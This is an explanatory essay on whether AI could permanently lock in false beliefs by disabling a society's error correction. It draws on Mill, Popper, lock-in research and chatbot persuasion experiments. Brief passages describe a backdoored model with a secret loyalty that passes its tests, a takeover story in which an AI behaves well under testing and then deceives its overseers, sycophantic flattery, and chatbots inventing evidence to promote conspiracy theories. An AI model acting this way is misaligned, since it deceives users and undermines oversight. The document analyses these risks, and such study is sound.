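# Could advanced AI destroy a society's ability to correct its own mistakes? The argument and the evidence

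## How a society corrects its mistakes, and what it means to lose that ability

Error correction is the process by which a society notices that a shared belief or policy is mistaken, spreads the finding, accepts it and acts on it. For example, doctors stopped bleeding patients, astronomers gave up the idea that the Sun circles the Earth, and parliaments have repealed many bad laws. Nobody designed the whole process, which works through laboratories, newspapers, courts, schools and elections, often badly.

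Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence could stop a society from correcting its mistakes. Much of the worry is about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. People now ask these systems questions they used to take to a teacher, a newspaper or a doctor. Suppose most people in a society learned about the world through a few such systems, and the systems were wrong about something important, whether by accident or because someone in power wanted them to be. It is not obvious who would find out, and a false belief might then last for generations. To judge how likely that is, it helps to know which parts of the correction process would have to fail.

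### Four stages, and a jar of meat extract

Before a society can correct a mistake, someone has to notice it, through research or through ordinary observation, as when a farmer sees that his seed has not come up. Other people then have to hear about it, mostly through a free press, but also through journals, books and gossip. Enough of them have to accept that it is a mistake, which takes open argument, because people seldom give up a belief before they have watched its defenders try to answer objections. Finally, someone with power has to act, for example by withdrawing a drug or repealing a law. Elections help at this stage because voters can replace a leader who refuses to act.

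The number of people who count as "enough" varies. A few dozen specialists may settle a point of chemistry, while ending a war may take half the electorate. The stages can also happen out of order, as when a minister acts on a finding that the public still rejects. But a failure at any stage can leave the mistake uncorrected, so a society can be very good at finding errors and still not correct them.

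For example, the German chemist Justus von Liebig promoted protein as the only true nutrient, the one that built the body and powered its muscles. In 1865 he launched "Extract of Meat", a concentrated syrup for making a restorative beef tea. Scientists, doctors and Florence Nightingale endorsed it enthusiastically, although Liebig had never rigorously tested the theory behind it. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, retold the story in *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026).

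Two other scientists, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus, did so in the same year. They climbed the Faulhorn, a mountain in the Swiss Alps, on a diet without protein, and measured the energy they spent and the nitrogen they excreted. Protein, unlike fat and carbohydrate, contains nitrogen, which the body excretes when it breaks protein down. The nitrogen in their urine therefore showed the most protein they could have burned, and that amount could not account for the climb. Fat and carbohydrate had fuelled it. Later studies supported this and also showed that the extract contained hardly any protein, so it would have been poor food even if Liebig had been right about muscles.

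People noticed the mistake almost at once, and word spread at least far enough for Liebig to have critics to fight. But the correction did not win acceptance. Liebig was better known than his critics and defended the theory aggressively instead of revising it, and according to Hu, it shaped research and diets for decades. Without acceptance there was little pressure on anyone to act, and the extract kept selling. A reader of the essay suggested that the claim and the sales had reinforced each other. Hu agreed that incentives were part of the problem, because correcting the record benefits everybody but almost nobody earns anything by doing it.

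Hu also partly credits Liebig for today's market in protein supplements. That seems overstated, since protein builds muscle regardless of what muscles burn for fuel, which gives buyers a reason unrelated to Liebig's theory. The argument about the decades of delay does not depend on this claim.

News of a discovery does not always spread. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity in 1865, but they hardly appeared in the scientific literature until 1900. A biographer of the geneticist William Bateson, replying to Hu, added that Bateson then had to fight the statistician Karl Pearson for six years before the work gained general attention. The first thirty-five years of delay came from few people knowing about Mendel's finding, and the next several from the resistance of people who did.

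### Why Mill and Popper put correction first

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why human opinions are on the whole fairly sensible when most people judge badly. He reckoned that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only comparatively better. Most of the eminent men of every past generation believed things that later generations know to be wrong. Mill's answer was that people's errors are "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them through discussion and experience. They need discussion as well as experience because the meaning of an experience is seldom obvious. Mill concluded that we can rely on human judgement only when "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand".

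Mill argued that a government that bans an opinion loses its best reason for thinking the opinion false, because we have grounds to trust a belief only when people have been free to try to refute it. He was answering the objection that governments can be wrong about taxes and wars too, yet nobody concludes that they should levy no taxes, so they may also risk error by banning opinions they sincerely think false and harmful. He applied his argument even to Newton's physics, which people could not have been so sure of had they not been free to question it. Because the argument holds for true beliefs as well as false ones, Mill valued the means of correction above any particular belief, since a society that keeps those means can recover a truth it has lost.

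Mill nonetheless counted the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution among the "pleasant falsehoods". He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Even after Luther, persecutors rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy and Flanders. Mill thought the one real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it, until one rediscovery comes at a favourable time and gains enough followers to survive. To make a false belief permanent, then, a censor would have to keep suppressing the truth for as long as people are able to rediscover it.

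The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar view by considering how science works. He meant his book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) as a contribution to the war against Hitler. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he argued that science owes its objectivity to "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than to individual scientists who try to be objective. Critics may attack any theory, whoever proposed it, and all sides agree to settle disputes by the kind of experience that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. These habits can produce fairly reliable knowledge even when the people involved are unreliable.

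Popper applied the idea to politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as philosophers had since Plato. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, he reduced the matter to one test, whether people can get rid of a government without bloodshed. A government that can lose office has a strong incentive to keep people content. The United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* quotes Popper conceding that democratic institutions do not ensure policies that are "right or wise". But rulers who suppress criticism also stop hearing what their policies are doing, and so keep making the same mistakes.

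Popper's voters must be able to tell that things are going badly and whom to blame, but they need not be wise or even well informed. He preferred two-party systems largely because they make it clearer whom to blame, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that divided government makes this less clear in the United States too. For correcting false beliefs, a more important limit of elections is that voters are unlikely to throw a government out over a mistake they share.

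The historian Yuval Noah Harari applied this line of thought to AI in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, using the term "self-correcting mechanism". *Review Harari Nexus SCMs and alien intelligence*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, gives one of the book's examples. The US Constitution, which opens with "We the People", is presented as the work of humans, who may therefore amend it, whereas the Bible is presented as divine in origin and gives humans no such power. Frank S. Robinson reports in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review for *Philosophy Now*, that Harari considers science and democracy mostly self-correcting and totalitarian states mostly not, because in those states all information flows to a centre that cannot deal with it.

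The reader's summary *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari* describes AI as new in this history because it takes part in the network as an agent, making decisions and producing ideas that people may not understand. Robinson argues that if AI superseded all other sources of information, the result would be "a recipe for non-correction", because AI does not detect the gaps in its own knowledge. But if people still have an independent check, a way to test a belief without relying on the system or authority being judged, such a gap is an ordinary error that somebody can find. Harari's advice, which the California Review of Books' *Nexus* quotes, is to give up fantasies of infallibility and do the "hard and rather mundane work" of building institutions that can correct themselves.

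### False consensus and lock-in

A false consensus is a false belief that nearly everyone in a society holds or publicly professes. (Psychologists use the phrase for the habit of overestimating how many people share one's opinions.) People who publicly profess a view they do not privately hold, because of social or political pressure, are engaging in preference falsification. Mill saw a lot of it in Victorian England, where he thought that public disapproval neither killed dissenters nor wiped out their opinions, but "induces men to disguise them". Correcting a sincerely held false belief requires someone to find the error, whereas if most people privately know better, the doubters only need to discover one another.

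Either kind of false consensus may be temporary. The usual term for one that does not end is "lock-in", but writers on AI use the term in at least two ways.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and, afterwards, a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. Lock-in in this sense is an event, a drop in uncertainty, and things can keep changing after it. For example, a society could lock itself into an endless cycle of boom and bust. Forethought finds the word awkward because it suggests a state no one can escape, when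 one of the central worries is that people in power could change things but never choose to. The definition is also vague, since nobody has said how large the drop in uncertainty has to be.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs has become dominant and persistent, while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. It gives geocentrism, the belief that the Sun and planets circle the Earth, as an example of a false belief that was locked in, and slavery and racism as harmful ones. The paper studies the feedback loop in which AI learns from people's opinions, influences them, then learns from the result. In its mathematical model, the definition of lock-in is stricter and requires the "irreversible" entrenchment of a belief.

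The definitions of lock-in disagree about geocentrism. The belief was dominant for well over a thousand years, so it meets the looser wording of Qiu and colleagues, but it fails their stricter one because astronomers did reverse it. It probably fails the Finnveden test as well, because people could still measure the sky, so the belief's long dominance never made it likely to last forever. The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. If one country won lasting supremacy over the rest, the range of likely futures might shrink a great deal while its citizens went on disagreeing about nearly everything. That could count as lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, but not under that of Qiu and colleagues.

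The Finnveden definition is more useful for a question about permanence. Under it, lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Those outcomes can be good or bad, so an event that ended slavery for all time would count. The advantage of the definition in Qiu and colleagues is that it can be measured. Nobody can observe the long-run future, so Qiu and colleagues use diversity loss as their indicator, which researchers can track. Diversity loss is a fall in the variety of ideas a population expresses, whether the remaining ideas are true or false. The indicator's weakness is that variety also falls when a population learns something.

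Epistemic lock-in fixes beliefs about facts, so that contrary evidence no longer changes them, while value lock-in fixes the aims and moral views of those with power. Forethought illustrates both with future people who can rewrite their own minds. A zealot might choose unshakeable certainty that a religion is true, and an extremist might choose an irrevocable preference for one political party. Only the zealot has given up error correction in the strict sense, because evidence bears on a factual belief in a way it does not bear on a preference. A regime with fixed aims might still be eager for accurate information about its harvests and its enemies' armies.

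Still, one kind of lock-in can lead to the other. Mill noticed that defenders of a doctrine often ask for its protection because it is useful to society, whether or not it is true. He observed that they will not let anyone dispute its usefulness either, and argued that a doctrine's truth is part of its usefulness. Rulers permanently attached to an aim may therefore forbid inquiry into any fact that threatens it. AI might make either kind of lock-in easier, mainly because machines could operate indefinitely without any change in their goals or beliefs.

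### Telling lost correction from its neighbours

A society has lost error correction on some question when one of the four stages has stopped working and nobody has a way around it. Misinformation, meaning false statements in circulation, is one of several more familiar problems that look similar, but a society can have a lot of it and still discover its mistakes. A thorough false consensus might involve almost no lying, because teachers and journalists would sincerely repeat what they had learned at school. Liebig, as Hu remarks, was wrong rather than dishonest.

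A society with a free press, fair elections and open universities can still believe something false, and probably every free society does on some subject. By the definition, it has not yet lost the ability to correct its mistakes, because a critic can still find the error, publish it and argue for a correction. The correction is just slow, partly because it waits for people to die. The physicist Max Planck, whom Forethought cites, suggested that science usually advances as a new generation replaces older scientists.

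Slow correction and stopped correction can look the same for decades. An observer in 1890 would have seen no sign that Mendel's work was about to surface. The treatment of people who challenge a belief is a better guide than the state of the belief itself. It matters whether they can get the data, find a publisher, and receive an answer instead of a punishment. The law is only part of this. Mill thought that stigma silenced the English, or at least those who had a living to earn, more effectively than legal penalties did. Slow correction can also do plenty of harm. Hu points out that self-correction "slower than the decisions it ought to inform" is not much of a safeguard.

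A society can lose the ability to correct its mistakes even while its beliefs are true. If its rulers forbid dissent and their official doctrine happens to be true, the citizens are right by luck. If circumstances change and the doctrine becomes false, nobody is allowed to say so. Mill called a belief in this condition a "dead dogma". Losing the ability to correct mistakes is therefore different from having a false consensus, though the fear about AI is that both would occur together. There is some consolation in Mill's observation that beliefs without grounds tend to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument" once discussion starts. A controlled consensus may then be brittle, but only if the control sometimes lapses.

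The same case shows why agreement is a poor sign that a society has lost the ability to correct its mistakes. Nearly everyone believes that the Earth goes round the Sun, and this is a true consensus, produced by evidence and open to checking by anyone willing to make patient observations with a telescope. Hu uses the term "synthetic consensus" for cases where a claim seems credible mainly because papers, textbooks, databases and AI systems keep repeating it and nobody goes back to the evidence. Such a claim may still be true. Hu adds that dissent doesn't prove anything either, and that the way to test both agreement and dissent is independent verification.

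The hardest case for the definition is a polarised society, divided into hostile camps that ignore each other's evidence. It has no consensus, so it cannot have a false one. Mill observed that for most people "the world" means the part of it they meet, such as their party, sect, church or class. They trust its infallibility and are untroubled that other such worlds believe the reverse. In a polarised society, people still notice mistakes and everybody hears about them, because each camp is eager to find the other's. But the camps do not accept each other's corrections. They are as hostile to each other as Popper's scientists, but have no common umpire. Qiu and colleagues expect that tailoring AI to each user would have a similar effect. It would replace one echo chamber for everybody, where people hear only their own views repeated, with a small one for each person, and in their model false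 beliefs can still lock in.

A society can lose the ability to correct its mistakes even when its members agree about very little. Recovering from that is probably easier than recovering from a false consensus. Someone who grows up in the mistaken camp has neighbours who hold the other view and can explain it. Where everyone agrees, a person who begins to doubt has to work out the alternative alone.

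## The argument that AI could make a false consensus permanent

For AI to put a whole society in that position and keep it there, five things would have to be true:

1. AI becomes a main route by which people form beliefs.
2. AI can move those beliefs away from the truth.
3. The influences of different AI systems mostly point the same way instead of cancelling out.
4. The means of correction weaken too.
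5. The resulting beliefs pass to new generations.

The argument needs all five premises. If only the last one were false, for example, a society might hold a mistaken belief for forty years and then drop it, as societies have often done without AI.

Different writers defend different parts of this argument. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for the first four premises. The paper, by thirty researchers including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook, describes three ways AI can damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people, sometimes because someone misuses it and sometimes because it tends to flatter its users. Second, it encourages cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, and people who do this may lose the ability to do the work themselves.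 Third, feedback loops among AI systems, and between AI and people, can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking answers is easier to mislead, and misled people write the text that later systems learn from. They think these feedback loops are already making ideas more alike and may later split people into groups as well. But they warn of decline, which is a weaker claim than permanence. They also think AI could improve human reasoning in ways no earlier tool has, but that this won't happen by default.

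### What the premises involve

The first premise requires people to let chatbots settle what they believe, not just to use them heavily. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this "belief offloading", which happens when a person endorses a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it, or keeps a belief because the system keeps affirming it. Taking a chatbot's word on which store to shop at is a harmless example. The paper separates cases where the user works through reasons the system offers from cases where the user takes little part. It also separates offloading that affects a single belief from offloading that changes related beliefs. A false consensus would require a lot of offloading in which users take little part and the effects spread to other beliefs.

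People have always believed things because a doctor or an encyclopedia said so. Forethought argues that relying on AI could be more dangerous, in an essay on how AI could help or harm people's efforts to work out what is true. If people deal with the world mainly through AI systems, anyone who can alter those systems has a new means of influence, because it may be much easier to influence many AI systems at once than many people or organisations.

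The second premise is partly about persuasion. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, and finds limited evidence on how large the effects of AI's growing ability to manipulate people will be.

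AI could also mislead people without being unusually persuasive. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for tools that steer people away from the truth undetected, because nobody has a good way to check the answers. For example, people are poor at telling an explanation that clarifies a concept from one that merely satisfies them, so a system trained on their ratings may learn to give satisfying explanations. One risk the essay describes is that, without anyone lying, a society might then decide wrongly whether digital minds are conscious, and either hand the future to beings that feel nothing or mistreat beings that do feel.

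Errors do less damage when they differ between sources, because people can catch them by comparing. The third premise is that AI errors will often be the same. The main reason to expect this is that a few companies build most of the systems by similar methods. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that the training that makes language models helpful and safe also narrows the range of ideas they express. When many people use similar models to draft speeches, summarise issues and make up their minds, public debate draws on fewer ways of describing a problem. Agreement may then reflect the models' shared leanings more than shared evidence.

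*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also describes how one error can multiply. An AI system reports a piece of news, other AI systems repeat it, and a claim with one source seems to have many. This is Hu's synthetic consensus, produced much faster. It does not establish the third premise, though, because people who describe a problem in the same terms can still disagree about the facts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that AI will convert populations to a single ideology.

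The fourth premise covers all four stages of error correction. Fewer people may notice mistakes if they lose the habit of working things out. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people less persistent and worse at working without it. Word of a mistake may also not spread. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a newspaper's competitors can see its errors and attack them, whereas a chatbot makes its errors in private conversations. People may not accept a correction if their own assistant keeps agreeing with them. And officials may be slow to act if AI lets anyone send them thousands of plausible complaints, all of which they must process.

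Forethought also identifies two forces that have limited the damage in the past but might stop doing so. The first is that distorting a society's beliefs used to take a lot of human work. A propagandist needed willing accomplices, and bigger distortions provoked more opposition and left fewer people willing to help. AI can do the work even if no one is willing to help. The second is that people adapt by losing trust in bad sources and inventing new ways of checking, but AI may change their surroundings faster than they can adapt.

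Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, adds that false beliefs may stop putting the groups that hold them at a disadvantage. Until now, groups with badly mistaken beliefs have tended to lose influence to groups with better ones. If people hand their decisions to capable AI systems, their own beliefs can get worse without their losing influence. Finnveden admits that nobody knows how important this kind of selection has been, but concludes that if things get bad enough they "might not be self-correcting".

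These are reasons to think correction could weaken, but they are not evidence that it will. Forethought thinks AI's overall effect on people's grasp of the truth could go either way. People are not infinitely suggestible, and they can often learn the truth from direct experience or from people in other countries. A regime or company that wanted to make a false consensus permanent would have to cut off those sources too.

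### A ruler, an AI system, or nobody

The five premises could come true in three ways. A ruler or a company could use AI to control what people believe, an AI system could control what people believe for its own purposes, or the premises could come true without anyone intending it.

To make a false consensus permanent, a ruler needs AI systems that obey, and needs most people to use them and nothing else. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about lock-in by a researcher who founded Formation Research, describes one way this could happen. Someone gains access to the training of a widely used AI system and gives it a secret loyalty, a hidden objective of helping that person. The system passes its tests because the loyalty shows only in certain situations. Once critical infrastructure depends on the system, that person seizes power and uses AI surveillance to make organised dissent nearly impossible.

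The people in that story need not believe anything false, because surveillance can produce a false consensus just by making them hide their real views (preference falsification). The ruler may be content with that. A company is more likely to lead people to sincerely believe false things, and might hardly notice it was doing so. Forethought suggests that a firm could use its own profits as a training signal without recognising how this would bias what its system tells people.

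To make a false consensus permanent for its own purposes, an AI system would need aims that its makers neither intended nor detected. It would also need a reason to prefer slowly deceiving people to a quicker method, and it is hard to think of one. A system that could deceive a whole society for generations, including its scientists and journalists, could presumably also steal money, break into computers or help stage a coup. In the standard story of an AI takeover, which *Here Are The Pathways* retells, the system behaves well under testing because good behaviour gets it deployed, and then makes its position hard to reverse. In that story, the system has to fool its overseers for a while, but what the public believes hardly matters.

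There are two replies, but neither helps the argument much. First, an AI system might find persuasion safer if it were too weak to use force and depended on people for electricity and chips. But a system that weak is also less likely to control a society's beliefs for generations. Second, a system might need people to hold just one false belief, that it is safe. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of violent AI takeover comes from people making that kind of mistake. However, the belief would only have to last until the takeover. A permanent false consensus makes more sense afterwards, as a way to keep people quiet, and by then the takeover itself would be a worse problem than the false beliefs.

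This objection is weaker against the case of a ruler, who may already have power and want to keep it, and it doesn't apply to the unintended version, in which nobody is seeking power. The unintended version requires many systems to make the same mistake by accident and people to go on trusting them. Forethought calls this continued trust "trust lock-in". People come to trust an early, mediocre tool before better ones exist, and the tool then steers them away from its rivals because that is how its maker earns money.

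Such a consensus would be the easiest of the three to fall into but probably the hardest to maintain, because nobody would be deliberately protecting it. The tool's maker wants people to keep using it, but has no particular interest in their being wrong about nutrition or the causes of a war. A researcher who disproved the belief would not be arrested, and the company might correct its product.

### Why it might last

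The fullest argument for the fifth premise is in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, which is also the source of the zealot and the extremist in the discussion of lock-in. MacAskill was answering people who think the effects of anything done today will eventually fade, unless it causes extinction. He argues that several technologies could make some effects last about as long as civilisation does. In each case, he assumes that somebody builds AGI and that it speeds up technological progress enormously.

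One mechanism is an institution that an AGI enforces. Suppose a single power dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put the AGI in charge of the country, or at least build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

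The constitution might protect free inquiry and include rules for its own amendment, in which case it would make error correction permanent. It might equally contain a doctrine that nobody may question.

Death has so far limited how long any tyrant could rule, but MacAskill thinks this may change. If Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Biological rulers might also stop ageing.

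The next generation might also stop being a source of new opinions. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks the population of a future dictatorship is more likely to support the regime sincerely, having come into existence with that attitude, than to dislike it secretly, as much of the population does in the novel *The Handmaid's Tale*. A population designed to believe would have no hidden doubters who might one day discover one another, as there are under preference falsification.

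Finally, fewer events would upset a ruler's plans. New inventions, failed harvests, blunders, rebellions and foreign armies have all brought regimes down. MacAskill argues that very advanced technology would allow much better forecasts and make rebellion easy to prevent. He also argues that new inventions would no longer surprise a society that had discovered nearly everything. Conquest would end if one power ruled the world, or if weapons favoured defenders so heavily that nobody could take anyone else's territory.

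Almost nothing in the history of civilisation has stayed fixed, which seems to count against all of this. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't show that change will continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always settles in a slot. Whether change continues depends on what has been causing it, and these technologies would remove most of those causes.

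The reply is sound but limited. A roulette ball settles because of friction, which already exists, while MacAskill's argument depends on technologies that mostly do not exist yet. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper from 2025, reports that MacAskill puts the chance of explosive, AI-driven progress in AI beginning within ten years at over one in three. MacAskill is not confident that the mechanisms will appear, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth working on.

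MacAskill also points out that a government doesn't have to make its power permanent in one step. If it can secure its power for ten years, it may use them to secure another twenty, and those to secure another forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". As an invented example, if each period is twice as long as the one before and the government has a 90% chance of surviving each, it has a 73% chance of lasting three periods, or seventy years, and a 35% chance of lasting ten, or a little over ten thousand years. These results depend heavily on the chance of surviving each period. If it is 70%, the government has a 34% chance of lasting seventy years and about a 3% chance of lasting ten periods.

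MacAskill is mainly concerned with value lock-in, and not all of its mechanisms apply to beliefs about facts. New evidence about facts keeps appearing, and a country whose government is wrong about its crops will go hungry, even if an AGI is in charge. A lasting false consensus is therefore most likely on subjects where mistakes do the rulers little harm, such as the country's own past or whether people live better elsewhere. The rulers might not share the false belief. Forethought can imagine an elite that keeps an accurate picture for itself while everyone else has a distorted one, or an elite misled by its own AI systems because they learned from the same polluted information. It does not know which is more likely.

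A reader of MacAskill's summary made a different objection, that several undying powers with conflicting values would presumably go on competing, and natural selection among them would leave the future about as open as the course of evolution. Weapons that favour defenders would partly answer this, because no power could then eliminate another. But a fixed balance between rival powers would preserve several doctrines, and anyone able to hear them could use each as an independent check on the others.

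### One consensus or several closed camps

Ozzie Gooen's *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (2025), which he labels speculative fiction, describes rival doctrines inside one society. It begins in 2028 and assumes that AI systems broadly do what their developers intend. People get their opinions from competing AI advisers. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement use DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. A few academics and hedge funds use DR-BAYSIAN, which is the most accurate but also slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to.

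The advisers bet against one another on their users' behalf. At first DR-BAYSIAN wins a lot of money, but its advantage then disappears. All the advisers come to agree about precise facts in the near future, where a wrong answer soon loses a bet. On everything else, the losing advisers develop worldviews that are extremely hard to test, or in which the bets are invalid or unimportant. They also compete for people who have not yet chosen a side, since a dollar spent on them has more effect than one spent on people who have. Eventually most people, and especially most people with money, are permanently attached to one adviser. They hand their resources over to their advisers, who trade with each other.

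This scenario is the polarised society of hostile camps rather than a false consensus. AI makes the hostility more durable, but nothing in the scenario would make one camp absorb the rest. The camps agree on near-term facts that can be checked, and what they agree on is true, but error correction has stopped on the large questions. People in a mistaken camp still have neighbours who think otherwise, though this is less of a consolation if an assistant mediates between them. Finnveden warns that people might use their assistants to shield themselves from arguments for views they consider abhorrent, even though those views could be right, and that some communities might press their members to do so.

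Camps may not close so completely. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that earlier fears about online filter bubbles were overstated, and that people are less segregated by politics online than in their face-to-face social networks. They think AI assistants could be different because they reply, adapt to each user and remember. This would become a problem for society only if assistants replaced or supplemented sources that used to show people disagreement, long-term memory and personalisation came into wide use, and companies gained more by keeping users than by correcting them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also think that public debate could become more uniform while private beliefs drift apart and harden, so the two outcomes may occur together.

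Gooen's story also bears on the hope, which Mill and Popper would have recognised, that competing AI systems would expose one another's errors. If one company's system misleads people, its rivals have a commercial reason to say so, and they can check it easily. Finnveden expects that AI could produce overwhelming evidence on questions much harder than those people can settle today. Partly for such reasons, even people who worry about lock-in can be hopeful. *Beware epistemic collapse* reports and disputes the view, from a paper MacAskill co-wrote, that superintelligence's effect on society's decision-making will "likely be positive overall".

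In Gooen's scenario for 2028, some intellectuals publish evaluations showing that DR-BAYSIAN is the most accurate adviser, but few people care, and DR-MAGA has become very good at making its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN. People may see a correction without accepting it. Competition between AI systems also does little to correct a mistake when the systems have all learned it from the same data, or when a government permits only one system.

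Even so, competition between AI companies is a serious obstacle to a single false consensus in an open society. A person who begins to doubt the consensus can ask another company's system to explain the alternative instead of working it out alone. The argument is most convincing where no other system will offer the alternative, either because the government can shut out rivals or because every system makes the same error and nobody can check.

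### Multiplying the chances

Someone who finds each of the five premises plausible should still be less confident that all five are true, because the chances multiply. As a purely illustrative example, if each premise had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

The argument's premises are unlikely to be independent. A government that controlled the only AI systems people used would need to do little more to make the influences on those people agree, and it could use the same systems to weaken the press and the universities. Parents who rely on an AI system are also likely to raise children who do. Suppose the first premise has a 50% chance of being true, and each later one has an 80% chance given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%.

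The difference between 3% and 20% depends on how closely the premises are linked and how likely each is once the earlier ones hold, and reasonable people can disagree about both. For the third premise, 80% looks fair under a dictatorship that permits only one chatbot, but much too high in a country with several competing chatbots. The total also depends on how long the belief has to last. Someone might accept the second set of numbers for the first four premises but think the belief would then have only a 10% chance of surviving the arrival of new generations. That would make the total about 2.6%, below the initial 3%.

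## Whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods, and how long the effect lasts

The argument's second premise is that AI can move people's beliefs away from the truth. Researchers can test this fairly directly by asking people what they believe, having them talk to a chatbot, and asking again. The size of the change matters, but so does whether true arguments change more minds than false ones. If they do, a chatbot that argues for a falsehood will tend to persuade fewer people than an honest rival, and a false consensus will be hard to build.

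In an encouraging early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because a file of correction data was added to the study's archive in September 2026. The original abstract gives the number of believers as 2,190, while the archive's summary, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, now gives it as 2,044.

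Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories so new that hardly any evidence against them exists. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected a conspiracy. Talking to a chatbot that argued against their theory lowered their belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with talking to it about something else, and worked better than reading a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

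In these experiments the chatbot argued for the truth, or at least for caution, so the results could not show whether the same technology would be as good at arguing for a falsehood.

### The same theories, argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether a chatbot could talk people into or out of a conspiracy theory. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then talked, typically for five to ten minutes, with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing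 for a falsehood.

The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100. The fourth experiment divided 1,272 people among the last three models listed and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which behaved differently.

| Model | Chatbot argued for the theory | Chatbot argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
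| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was not detectably more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. But arguments against a theory were more likely to change people's minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory mostly convinced people that it might have some truth to it.

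Participants were poor at noticing that a chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they thought the chatbot that promoted the theory had slightly stronger arguments and gave them more new information, and they judged the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. One possible reason is that the promoting chatbot agreed with a suspicion people already half held. The paper also reports a combined analysis of all four experiments, in which the ratings slightly favour the chatbot that argued against the theories, and it does not explain why the results conflict. It is therefore unclear whether people prefer a misleading chatbot, but if they rated it lower, the difference was small.

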